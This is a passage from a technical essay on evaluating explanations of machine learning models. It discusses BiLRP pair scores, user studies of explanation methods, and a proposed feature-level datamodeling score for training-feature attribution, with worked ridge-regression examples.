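where Wᵢ is column i of W. Every term contains one feature from each input, so none belongs to a single feature. The ridge model's credits have the same form. For the test point (0, 3) and the training point (0, 2), the pair of second features gets all 2.4, and the other three pairs get nothing.

### How BiLRP scores pairs

Deep networks aren't linear, so Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pairs. They run LRP backward from each hidden feature separately, once through each input. Let Rᵢₘ be the relevance that feature i of the first input receives from hidden feature m, and let R′ⱼₘ be the same for feature j of the second input. Then

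score of the pair (i, j) = Σₘ Rᵢₘ R′ⱼₘ

For example, suppose one hidden feature assigns a relevance of 2 to the ears in one photograph and 3 to the ears in another, and no other hidden feature responds to ears. The pair of ears then scores 2 × 3 = 6. In networks with rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms, the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity.

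The number of backward passes grows with the number of hidden features. The VGG-16 layer that Eberle and colleagues used has 8,192 features for photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, so they first compressed the features to 100 with a random projection. They also merged pixels into blocks of 8 by 8, which reduced 268 million pairs of pixels to 65,536 pairs of blocks.

Adding up each row of the finished table gives a heatmap on the first input, and adding up each column gives one on the second. With the same LRP rules and no constant terms, these are the two heatmaps that DualXDA produces, apart from the coefficient. DualXDA could therefore also produce a full table, but it would need many more backward passes.

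### What two heatmaps lose

Suppose a training photograph *a* and a test photograph *b* each show an animal's ears (feature 1) and snout (feature 2), with every feature equal to 1. Model A matches ears with ears and snouts with snouts, so its similarity is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Model B treats the two parts as interchangeable, so its similarity is ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
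| Table of pair scores | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] |
| Heatmap on the training photograph | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Heatmap on the test photograph | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Similarity of the complete photographs | 2 | 2 |
| After removing the training ears | 1 | 1 |
| After removing the ears from both | 1 | 0.5 |
| After removing the training ears and the test snout | 0 | 0.5 |

Masking only the training photograph has the same effect in both models, and they differ only when a tester masks both photographs. That difference matters to a developer who plans to crop the ears out of the training photograph. If a test photograph shows only ears, the crop would remove all of its similarity to the training photograph in model A but only half of it in model B.

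The wrapper that adapts Quantus to training images keeps the test image fixed, so it would give the same results for both models no matter how many masks it used.

### Counting matching digits

Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with known matches. They wrote a program that counts the matching digits in two random six-digit sequences, then trained a network to reproduce the counts almost exactly. The ground truth is a 6 by 6 table that marks the matching pairs. Each method's result also reduces to a 6 by 6 table, R, which they compared with the true table, T, by cosine similarity:

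cosine similarity = Σᵢⱼ TᵢⱼRᵢⱼ / (‖T‖ ‖R‖)

A perfect match scores 1. Model B's table would score 0.71 against model A's, so the benchmark can detect the difference that the heatmaps don't show.

| Method | How it scores a pair of features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Square of the product of the two features | 0.31 |
| Curvature | Square of the similarity's second derivative | 0.30 |
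| Hessian × Product | Second derivative times both features | 0.77 |
| BiLRP | Sum of products of LRP relevances | 0.89 |

The two lowest results are about what a useless table with the same score in every cell would get. If k of the 36 pairs have equal digits, such a table has a cosine similarity of √k/6. Two random sequences have 3.6 equal pairs on average, and three or four equal pairs give a similarity of 0.29 to 0.33.

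BiLRP's lead over Hessian × Product is less certain than it looks, because the known matches probably guided the choice of its parameter γ. This parameter gives extra weight to positive connections, and at γ = 0 the two methods are identical. The result of 0.89 is for γ = 0.09, and Eberle and colleagues found that small values above zero work best on this task. For VGG-16, where no one knows the correct matches, they used values of up to 0.5 in some layers.

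The benchmark also assumes that two models with the same outputs have the same explanation. The network gives the same outputs as the program on valid digit sequences, but its derivatives also depend on its behavior at inputs between those sequences. A derivative-based method can describe that behavior correctly and still lose points.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) describes a similar test for language. They fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, so the correct explanation links each shared noun to its copy. The average cosine similarity to the correct explanation was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Simply comparing the model's token embeddings scored 0.67, although it mostly linked identical words of every kind. Hessian × Product was a strong second on digits but came last here, so a method's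 rank on one such task doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

BERT also learned its task less exactly than the digit network did. Its predictions for new sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. An explanation that accurately showed BERT's mistakes would score below 1, so the benchmark can't show how much of the 0.19 shortfall is due to BERT and how much to BiLRP.

People could label matches in ordinary text instead. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* points to datasets that researchers might repurpose, including one with labeled relations between segments of two texts. But such labels record which parts people consider alike, and a model may compare something else. The survey concludes that no existing method can guarantee faithful explanations of similarity, and that there may be no single best explanation.

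### Masking one input or both

Without known matches, researchers usually mask features and measure the effect. Vasileiou and Eberle did this for sentences from standard similarity datasets. They added up the pair scores to get one score per token, then rebuilt one sentence by adding its tokens from highest score to lowest. After each step, they measured how far the partial sentence's hidden features were from the complete sentence's. The distance fell fastest across their models and datasets when BiLRP's scores set the order. This supports the token scores, but the test doesn't use the individual pair scores, and the second sentence affects only the order of the tokens.

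Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, studied CLIP models, which compare photographs with captions using a separate network for each. Their method starts from

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

where f is the similarity, r_a is a black image and r_b is a caption made of filler tokens. The subtractions leave only what the photograph and caption contribute together. The method divides this amount among pairs of features by extending integrated gradients to two inputs.

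In one test, Moeller and colleagues removed image patches in order of their scores and left the caption intact. For a fine-tuned CLIP model, the area under the similarity curve was 65.9, where lower is better. Removing patches in random order gave 85.0, and three of the four competing methods did worse than random. This is good evidence that the method finds important patches. But ordering patches requires only one score per patch, so this test couldn't distinguish model A from model B either.

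Their *pointing game* does use pairs. For an object that the caption mentions, such as a clock, it checks whether the patch with the highest score for that word lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. On photographs from the COCO dataset, their method succeeded for 79.0% of objects with OpenAI's CLIP model, compared with 54.6% for the next best method.

The same method succeeded for 63.3% of objects with a CLIP model trained on another dataset, LAION, and for 83.2% after that model was fine-tuned on COCO. Moeller and colleagues take this rise as evidence that the model got better at linking words to objects. That is plausible, but it means the score depends on both the model and the explanation, so a low score could come from a problem with either.

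They also changed captions by replacing one object with a plausible alternative, without blanking anything out. In a small set of hand-annotated examples, both the similarity and the pair score between the changed word and the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the pair score in 74.1%. This kind of edit would suit training examples well, because the model would not be trained on half-blank images.

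Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, masked both inputs at once. Their explanation, FIxLIP, predicts the similarity for any set M of visible patches and tokens:

predicted similarity = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum covers single features in M, the second covers pairs in M, and e₀ is a constant. The metric is the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's actual similarities over many random masks. It would distinguish the tables of models A and B because these tables predict different results when both photographs have missing parts.

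Competing methods had correlations of around 0.5. FIxLIP did better, but it fits its scores to minimize the error of these same predictions, so its lead partly reflects the choice of metric. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied the same joint masking to a model for biomedical images and text.

Baniecki and colleagues also extended the pointing game by combining four photographs into one image and naming all four objects in the text. A method does well if it gives positive scores to each word paired with its own object and negative scores to mismatched pairs. A random explanation scores 0.25. Methods that give one score per feature reached 0.28 to 0.37, while methods that score pairs reached 0.81 to 0.92. A large gap was predictable, because a single heatmap can't show which word goes with which object.

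The method of Moeller and colleagues had the best result, 0.92, but it did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues ranked sets of patches and tokens for insertion and deletion. They suggest that it fails there because it scores only pairs of a word and a patch, leaving out single features and pairs within the same input. Metrics for pairs can therefore disagree as much as metrics for ordinary heatmaps.

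### What carries over to training examples

Joint masking works directly on an influence score that is an inner product of hidden features. A tester could make 100 masked versions of a training photograph and 100 of a test photograph, then run the network on each. Those 200 runs give 10,000 combinations to compare with the pair table, because the network processes the two photographs separately. A tester could also reuse the digit benchmark by making the digit network DualXDA's feature extractor and checking whether the explanation links the right digits.

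Both tests leave the trained model fixed, and training can reverse their results. In the earlier example of a support vector machine (SVM), the cat photograph had hidden features (1, 0) and a coefficient of ½. It contributed 1.5 to the cat score of a test photograph with hidden features (3, 1). Suppose an edit weakens the cat photograph's features to (0.5, 0):

| | Coefficient | Contribution to the cat score |
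|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Edited photograph, same SVM | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Edited photograph, retrained SVM | 2 | 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 |

With the SVM fixed, the contribution halves, as the pair table implies. But a retrained SVM needs a larger weight to classify the weaker photograph by the same margin, so the contribution doubles (provided C is at least 2). A pair table can therefore pass every joint masking test and still predict the wrong direction for the retraining effect.

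### Similar inputs that the model never trained on

The SVM example concerns a photograph that the SVM trained on, but a similarity score can also compare images that the model never trained on. Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to illustrations from astronomy textbooks of the 15th to 17th centuries, using a VGG-16 network already trained on other images. They paired a test illustration with the most similar one in the collection's training set, and BiLRP produced a complete table of matches even though the network had learned nothing from that set. Removing the "training" illustration and retraining VGG-16 would therefore not change the similarity model.

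The same problem can occur with an example that the model did train on. The digit network would very probably have learned to count matches just as well without one of its training sequences. An explanation of that sequence's similarity to a test sequence could have a perfect cosine similarity with the truth even though the sequence's retraining effect was close to zero.

Methods based on similarity can also select different training examples than gradient-based methods do. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the training examples that various methods select for language models. In one case it presents as a high point of agreement, a gradient-based method and a method based on similar representations shared only three of their top five examples.

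Similarity explanations can still reveal what a model has learned. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applied BiLRP to a medical model that represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar. BiLRP attributed this similarity to matches between written annotations on the scans, not between signs of disease. This helped explain why a classifier built on the model wrongly labeled as positive 40% of the COVID-negative scans that came from the same source as the COVID-19 scans.

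They found a similar reliance on text in a general CLIP model, which matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of each picture. When they added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This supports the explanation, because the logo could no longer help the classifier tell the trucks apart.

But the matches don't show which training examples taught CLIP to rely on text. Kauffmann and colleagues trace this reliance to CLIP's training task, which rewards features that help match images with text. Part of their evidence is that two models trained with different methods matched the trucks themselves. Finding the responsible examples would require changing the training data, for instance by erasing the writing from some images, and retraining the model.

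Joint masking can make such an experiment more informative. Each edited version of the training data requires a separate training run, but the tester can then run the retrained model on many masked versions of the test image with little extra computation. If erasing the writing from the training images changes predictions only for versions of the test image where the writing is visible, the tester has evidence that the two features match and that training connects them.

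## Can usefulness to people serve as the metric?

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model's behavior. Another approach is to give the explanation to people and measure whether it helps them do a task. This would avoid the choice between shares, sensitivities and retraining effects, because explanations would be judged by whether they help with the task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out this position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and describe three levels of evaluation. The best evidence comes from experts doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help. A less expensive version gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. The third level uses a formal proxy, such as a deletion score, instead of people, and they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people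 have validated the proxy.

The user does not have to be a person. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge training data attribution by how well it guides decisions about a model's initial training. Heatmaps, however, are usually made for people to look at.

### Helpful but unfaithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* objects that an explanation can help people without being faithful. In its fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer judges 80 of them correctly, while one who rejects the answers with highlighted punctuation judges all 100 correctly. The highlights help the user, but they are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

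People also trust explanations that mislead them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicts whether defendants are too risky to release on bail. It used race and gender, the two features that the law students in their survey most wanted it to ignore. Lakkaraju and Bastani then generated simple rule sets that matched at least 97% of the model's predictions, some of which used neither feature.

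Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% trusted it enough to deploy it. The share rose to 70% among those who saw rules that left out race and gender, and to 88% among those whose rules also included features the students considered relevant, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A training heatmap could mislead people in the same way by highlighting the rude words in "shut up!" when the model had learned from the exclamation mark.

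*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people who based their trust on the explanation trusted misleading explanations about as much as honest ones. Ratings of trust are therefore poor evidence of quality, and a task with a known correct answer is a better test. Some studies of training data attribution have nevertheless collected such ratings. For *DIVINE* (2021), for example, ten people rated how trustworthy sets of influential training images seemed.

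### Nine students looking for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used such a task in their user study. They planted words in film reviews so that the words effectively determined the sentiment label in the training data but were unrelated to it in the test data. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

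Nine graduate students from the researchers' institutions each did three tasks, and each task used a different explanation method and a different type of planted word. In each task, the student saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words and the label that went with them. Students could also enter new text to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Accuracy in finding planted words | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
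|---|---|---|---|
| Training data attribution (relative influence) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (relative influence with gradients) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who got whole training reviews mostly gave up early, which supports the original argument for highlighting features within them.

The study reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. With nine students, a difference between two methods is significant in a standard paired test if the average difference exceeds 0.77 times the standard deviation of the students' individual differences. The lead of 43.3 points over training data attribution would be significant for any standard deviation below 56 points, so it is probably real. The lead of 15.4 points over ordinary feature attribution would be significant only if the standard deviation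 were below 20 points, which is a narrow spread for students who each had a different type of planted word with each method. With random pairing, only about three students saw each combination of method and word type, so one method may have had the easier words.

Even if the lead were certain, its cause would be unclear. Students with training-feature explanations also queried the model most, so they may have found some of the words by experimenting. A useful control would show the same training reviews with random words highlighted. A program that lists the words most strongly associated with each label would probably have helped students too, even though it doesn't use the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues excluded such programs because they don't explain specific errors.

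The planted words also appeared in the test reviews, so the study didn't cover cases like the sheep without a red square, where the feature is missing from the test input.

### Matching regions in training and test images

Much larger studies have tested explanations that match regions of a test image with regions of training images. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Two of the methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, small patches from training images.

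In one task, participants saw a predicted bird species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. In another task, they used only the explanations to choose the correct prediction from four. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

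One reason may be that models measure similarity differently from how people judge it. Participants' ratings of how alike the matched regions looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. But *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' similarity values and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. The results may therefore partly reflect how the explanations were presented. Still, with a later prototype method, *EPIC* (2025), participants also recognized correct predictions but struggled to identify wrong ones.

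*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the matched regions. Its two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, retrieve the 50 training images most similar to the test image, then rerank them by how well each one's five best-matching patches match patches in the test image. The most common class among the top 20 becomes the prediction. Participants saw up to five of these training images with boxes around the matching patches, then accepted or rejected the prediction. Other groups saw the training images without the boxes. Half of the predictions that participants judged were wrong, and about 60 people took part in each condition on each dataset.

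| Explanation | Accuracy on bird species | Accuracy on ImageNet (general photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.50% | 81.56% |
| Similar training images, ranked by whole image | 64.75% | 75.76% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 77.72% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64% | 78.87% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 77.56% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72% | 77.23% |

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 and 4.0 points, both statistically significant. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people with no explanation did best. Comparisons between classifiers are less reliable, because each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images.

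The gain on birds also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. People with CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.45% of wrong predictions, compared with 41.22% for people with no explanation. But they accepted only 85.99% of correct predictions, compared with 89.87%. If these rates stay the same, the explanation helps only when the classifier is right less than about 76% of the time. At 85%, which is close to these classifiers' actual accuracy on birds, people with the boxes would be right 81.1% of the time and people with no explanation 82.6%. Someone who accepted every prediction would do better than both groups, being right 85% of the time.

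In a follow-up, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let machine learning experts choose which patches CHM-Corr used and watch the prediction change. Across 1,400 decisions, the 18 experts were 73.57% accurate with this tool and 72.68% accurate with fixed explanations, which is not a significant difference. With either version, they recognized only about 60% of the wrong predictions as wrong.

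None of these methods estimates training influence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree build the comparison into the model, while EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr retrieve neighbors, which may have had little effect on training. But the studies do show how people respond to matched regions, and the results give reason to doubt that a correct match will help them.

### What developers want

In these studies, the researchers chose the task. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who use or develop machine learning systems outside academia to find out what they would use training data attribution for. None of them had heard of it. Developers thought it could help with debugging, since faulty data often caused their models' errors, but people who only used the systems had little interest in training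 data.

The researchers then asked 31 developers to explore two imaginary debugging problems, one about identifying birds and one about credit scores. The participants could define a training example's relevance by the effect of removing it (38% of choices), changing its label (23%) or giving it more weight (39%). They showed no significant preference, and explained that the right action depended on what they thought had caused the error.

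They did agree about the number of examples. In 64% of cases they asked for ten, the maximum allowed, and nobody asked for just one. Training-feature attribution usually produces a separate heatmap for each training example, and ten heatmaps may be too much to examine. A combined summary, like the word lists of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, may be more useful.

One interviewee suggested combining training data attribution with feature attribution. The researchers recommend studying this, though they warn that people may rely too much on feature attributions. The survey did not offer editing part of a training example as an option, and it measured which settings developers preferred without testing whether those settings helped them fix anything.

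Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, did have people repair a model. They added colored squares to the training images of 100 bird species, using a different color for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on them. They then asked 31 lay participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. After each removal, the software found another set of weights that kept the model accurate. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes, and the model's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

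This shows that people without training can use feature-level explanations to edit a model. But the participants disagreed widely about which prototypes to remove. Although they all had the same model and instructions, the number they removed had a standard deviation of 44.6. The study compared editing methods and had no group that worked without explanations. The participants also edited a model with built-in prototypes, which is easier than finding the cause of an error from influence heatmaps.

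### What a user study can establish

With a good control group, a user study can show that an explanation helps certain people do a certain task. A developer choosing a debugging tool may care about little else. But the result is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. The fictional punctuation highlights would help people even though they are unfaithful. CHM-Corr's boxes mark the patches that the classifier uses to rank training images on both ImageNet and birds, but they improved people's decisions only on birds.

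Some tasks bring the two closer together. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people what they would have to change to get a different output. For training-feature attribution, a tester could ask which part of a training image to edit, then make the edit and retrain the model. If the output changed as intended, that would show that the person had found something that affects the prediction. But people might recognize a red square as suspicious without any heatmap, so the test would still need a group that saw the images without heatmaps.

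Usefulness also varies too much for one study to establish a method's quality. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a summary of a language model's reasoning worked very well for people who knew how to solve the problem, but it was the least helpful kind of explanation for people only somewhat familiar with the problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and acknowledge that filling it would be expensive.

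In the bird study, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, and CHM-Corr's boxes raised accuracy by 4.0 points. The formula used earlier for training runs gives 2 × 7.85 × (8.6/4.0)², or about 73 people per condition, to detect a gain of that size. A table of ten methods and five tasks would need 3,650 sessions. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and their ProtoPNet sessions averaged 13.6 minutes. At that pay and length, the table would cost about $10,000, which many laboratories could afford. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are usually the time and expertise needed to design the study.

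The people most likely to use training-feature attribution are developers, though, and Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues paid each developer in their study €25. At that rate the table would cost about €91,000, and recruiting that many developers would probably be harder than paying them. Each change to a method, such as a different amount of smoothing, would also require new participants or new planted features, because people who have already found a planted word know the answer.

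## What would a validated metric have to measure?

User studies can show that an explanation helps people, but a developer who wants to know whether it is correct still needs a metric for faithfulness. The weaknesses of existing tests suggest six requirements for that metric, each of which can be paired with a check that a bad metric would fail.

### Six requirements

Researchers need to state what a metric is meant to measure. Under Sarpong and Commey's checklist, they state the model, the exact output (such as a probability or a loss) and what counts as a feature. For training features, they would also have to state the label rule, the replacement value and the training procedure. In the ridge model, the second feature of the training point (0, 2) has a share of +2.4 in the prediction, while a tiny edit to it followed by retraining has an effect of −0.72 per unit. This example can be used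 to check a metric, since a metric for shares should score the first answer higher and a metric for tiny edits should score the second higher.

The target should also specify whether the highlighted features have to be necessary or sufficient. For ordinary feature attribution, Sridhar and colleagues define one metric that keeps only the top features and another that removes them. On training data, the two can give very different results. If the ridge model's training set contains two copies of (0, 2), the prediction for the test point (0, 3) is 2.67. Suppose an explanation highlights the second feature of only one copy. Setting the other copy's second feature to zero and retraining preserves 90% of the prediction, so the highlighted feature is almost sufficient. Setting the highlighted feature to zero instead lowers the prediction by only 10%, so it is barely necessary.

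The metric must also depend on the test input. The photograph of a person and a dog used by Bacha and George has one heatmap for a test image of a person and another for a test image of a dog. Let q(h, t) be the metric's score for heatmap h when the test image is t. If the tester knows that both heatmaps are right, the metric should satisfy

q(person heatmap, person) + q(dog heatmap, dog) > q(dog heatmap, person) + q(person heatmap, dog)

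Adding the scores cancels any advantage that one heatmap has for both test images. For instance, a metric that rewards only compact highlights might give the dog heatmap 0.9 and the person heatmap 0.5 whatever the test image shows. Both sums are then 1.4, so the metric fails.

A validated metric would have to measure how well an explanation assigns credit to features separately from how well it chooses training examples. A tester can check this by keeping the same examples and influence scores, but either spreading each example's score evenly over its features or shuffling the feature scores within each example. If these altered explanations do as well as the original, the metric measures only the choice of examples.

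Some explanations also claim that a certain training feature matters because of a certain test feature. A metric for such pairs needs to edit both sides. If p is the prediction after retraining, the effect of a pair is

pair effect = [p(both intact) − p(training feature removed)] − [p(test feature removed) − p(both removed)]

For the test point (3, 3), the ridge model predicts 2.5 + 2.4 = 4.9. The second feature of the training example (0, 2) has a pair score of (4.9 − 2.5) − (2.5 − 2.5) = 2.4 with the test point's second feature, and (4.9 − 2.5) − (2.4 − 0) = 0 with its first. To check a metric, the tester can rearrange a correct table of pair scores without changing its row and column totals. The metric's score should then fall.

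A result must exceed the variation between training runs. A placebo test can check whether the metric accounts for this variation. The tester trains two groups of models on identical data, labels one group "masked", and runs the metric as usual. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of such trials should show an effect. If more do, the metric's confidence intervals are too narrow.

Finally, the values that replace removed features have to be realistic. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) warns that a model probably doesn't process a corrupted sentence the same way as the full one. When training examples are corrupted, the model can also learn from the corruption. One check is to train a separate network on the masks alone. If it can predict the labels, the masks reveal them. The gray squares that replaced the red squares on the sheep photographs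 would fail this check completely.

### A feature-level datamodeling score

One way to meet most of these requirements is to adapt the linear datamodeling score, which compares summed influence scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. The feature-level version below is an illustration, not an existing standard.

The tester divides each training example into feature groups, such as the squares of a grid laid over a photograph. A mask Mⱼ removes some groups from some examples. Let τᵢ_g be the credit that the explanation gives to group g of training example i, and let f be the test output after training. Then

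score = ρ(Σ_{(i,g) in Mⱼ} τᵢ_g, f(original data) − f(data masked by Mⱼ)), over the masks M₁, …, M_m

where ρ is the rank correlation. A metric for ordinary heatmaps, *faithfulness correlation*, does the same for the features of one input without retraining.

Every mask should affect the same examples and remove the same number of groups from each one. An explanation that spreads each example's influence score evenly across its groups then predicts the same change for every mask, so it can't get a good score merely by finding the right examples.

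The ridge model is small enough to work this through. Its three training points have two features each, and each mask sets one feature per point to zero while the labels stay fixed. The test point is (3, 3). The table compares the actual fall in the prediction with the fall that four explanations predict:

| Feature masked in (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Actual fall | Shares | Shares swapped within each point | Shares spread evenly | Effects of single edits |
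|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.45 | 0.1 |
| Second, first, first | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.45 | 1.0 |
| Second, second, second | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 2.4 |
| First, first, first | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.45 | 1.1 |
| Rank correlation with the actual fall | | 1 | −1 | undefined | 0.8 |

For example, the mask in the first row removes the 1 from (1, 0) and two features that were already zero. Retraining lowers w₁ from 5/6 to 4/5, so the prediction falls by 0.1.

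The shares, the swapped shares and the evenly spread shares all have the same influence scores, so the original linear datamodeling score is the same for all three, while the feature-level score separates them completely.

The last column contains the exact effect of masking each feature alone and retraining, but it scores only 0.8. The final mask removes the first features of both (1, 0) and (2, 0), which carry the same information. Removing both has more than twice the effect that the single edits imply. The metric therefore favors explanations that account for redundancy, and it would be unfair to a method designed to predict the effects of single edits.

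Rank correlation also ignores the size of the credits. The shares get a perfect score even though they predict a fall of 2.0 where the actual fall is 1.0. If the target includes the size of the effect, the tester should report the average error as well.

### How many examples should a mask affect?

In a realistic version, the tester could lay a 4 by 4 grid over CIFAR-10 photographs and remove 8 of the 16 squares from each selected photograph. With 100 masks and five training runs per mask, the test takes 500 runs. It needs no runs on the original data, because subtracting the original result from every masked result wouldn't change their ranks.

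If the masks cover photographs chosen without regard to the test image, the same 500 models can be used for every test image. Training them takes 25 to 42 hours on one graphics processor, at three to five minutes per run. If the tester instead masks only the 20 most influential photographs for each of 50 test images, each test image needs its own 500 models, which brings the total to 25,000 runs, or 52 to 87 days.

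A research group could manage even the larger total of 1,250 to 2,083 hours of processor time, since Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 hours for the main comparison of attribution methods in their benchmark. This does not extend to large language models, because each run takes far more computation.

Masking few photographs isolates their heatmaps but produces a weak signal. Suppose the choice of squares in one photograph typically shifts the test output by 0.01σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs on identical data. If the shifts from K photographs are independent and add up, the total has a standard deviation of 0.01σ√K. Averaging r runs per mask reduces the noise to σ/√r, so even a perfect explanation can expect a correlation of only about

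ceiling = 0.01√K / √(0.0001K + 1/r)

With five runs per mask, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.10 for masking 20 photographs and 0.91 for masking 10,000. A correlation over 100 masks has to exceed about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so masking 20 photographs can't show whether the explanation of one test image is right. An average over 50 test images might still show that the method works better than chance.

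Masking 10,000 photographs has its own problems. Most of the photographs probably affect any one prediction by much less than 0.01σ, so the real ceiling would be lower. Good heatmaps on some photographs can hide bad ones on others. The retrained networks also learn from thousands of half-covered photographs, so they may differ from the network that the heatmaps explain.

A sensible compromise would be to start by masking many photographs, then mask fewer until the ceiling is too low to be useful. The tester can estimate the ceiling without using an explanation, by training two sets of models on the same masks and taking the square root of the correlation between their outputs.

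Fixing all random choices in training, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, would raise the ceiling to 1 and reduce the 500 runs to 100. But they point out that when training responds erratically to small changes in the data, no method that adds up separate scores can predict the outcome well. A low score might then be due to the training routine rather than the heatmaps.

### Testing the metric itself

A metric can be bad even when its design looks reasonable, so metrics need to be tested too. This is called *meta-evaluation*. The most developed tool for it is MetaQuantus, which *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced for ordinary heatmaps. Because the correct explanations aren't known, MetaQuantus can test only whether a metric behaves consistently (its *reliability*), not whether it measures what it should (its *validity*).

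MetaQuantus makes two kinds of change to the input or to the model's parameters. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive change alters it. For example, the software might multiply each parameter by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor change or 2 for a disruptive one. It then computes new heatmaps, scores them with the metric, and measures four things:

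- whether the metric's scores stay similar after a minor change
- whether they differ after a disruptive change
- how often explanation methods keep their rank after a minor change
- how often the metric gives a worse score after a disruptive change

The first two of the four measures use the p-value of a test for whether the scores have changed, and the second is reversed so that higher is always better. The final result is the average of all four. In one ImageNet test, a version of the deletion metric got 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, for an average of 0.774.

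None of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested reached the maximum score of 1, but even a good metric could fall short of it. If a minor change only adds random noise to the scores, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A metric that was otherwise perfect would then get (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. Of the 20 ImageNet results for the first quantity, 15 lie between 0.45 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from random noise.

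On ImageNet, the metrics with the highest and lowest average scores both measured faithfulness. Deletion scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. After minor changes, explanation methods kept their rank under faithfulness correlation only about a third of the time, which is no better than ranking the three methods at random. The feature-level score has the same structure, so it may be unstable too. Using identical masks for every method would remove one source of instability, but only a test could show whether that is enough.

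Localization metrics had a different weakness. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. In one test, its score got worse after a disruptive change only 2.6% of the time. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the marked regions are often so large that even a bad heatmap hits them. The pointing game also records only hits and misses, so many comparisons probably end in a tie, which the test counts as a failure.

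### Damaging training heatmaps on purpose

MetaQuantus needs changes before it can test metrics for training heatmaps. Its disruptive noise gives the network parameters that no training data produced. The network then has no correct training-feature explanation, so it's unclear what would count as a worse one. The tester should instead damage the explanation directly, or change the training data and retrain.

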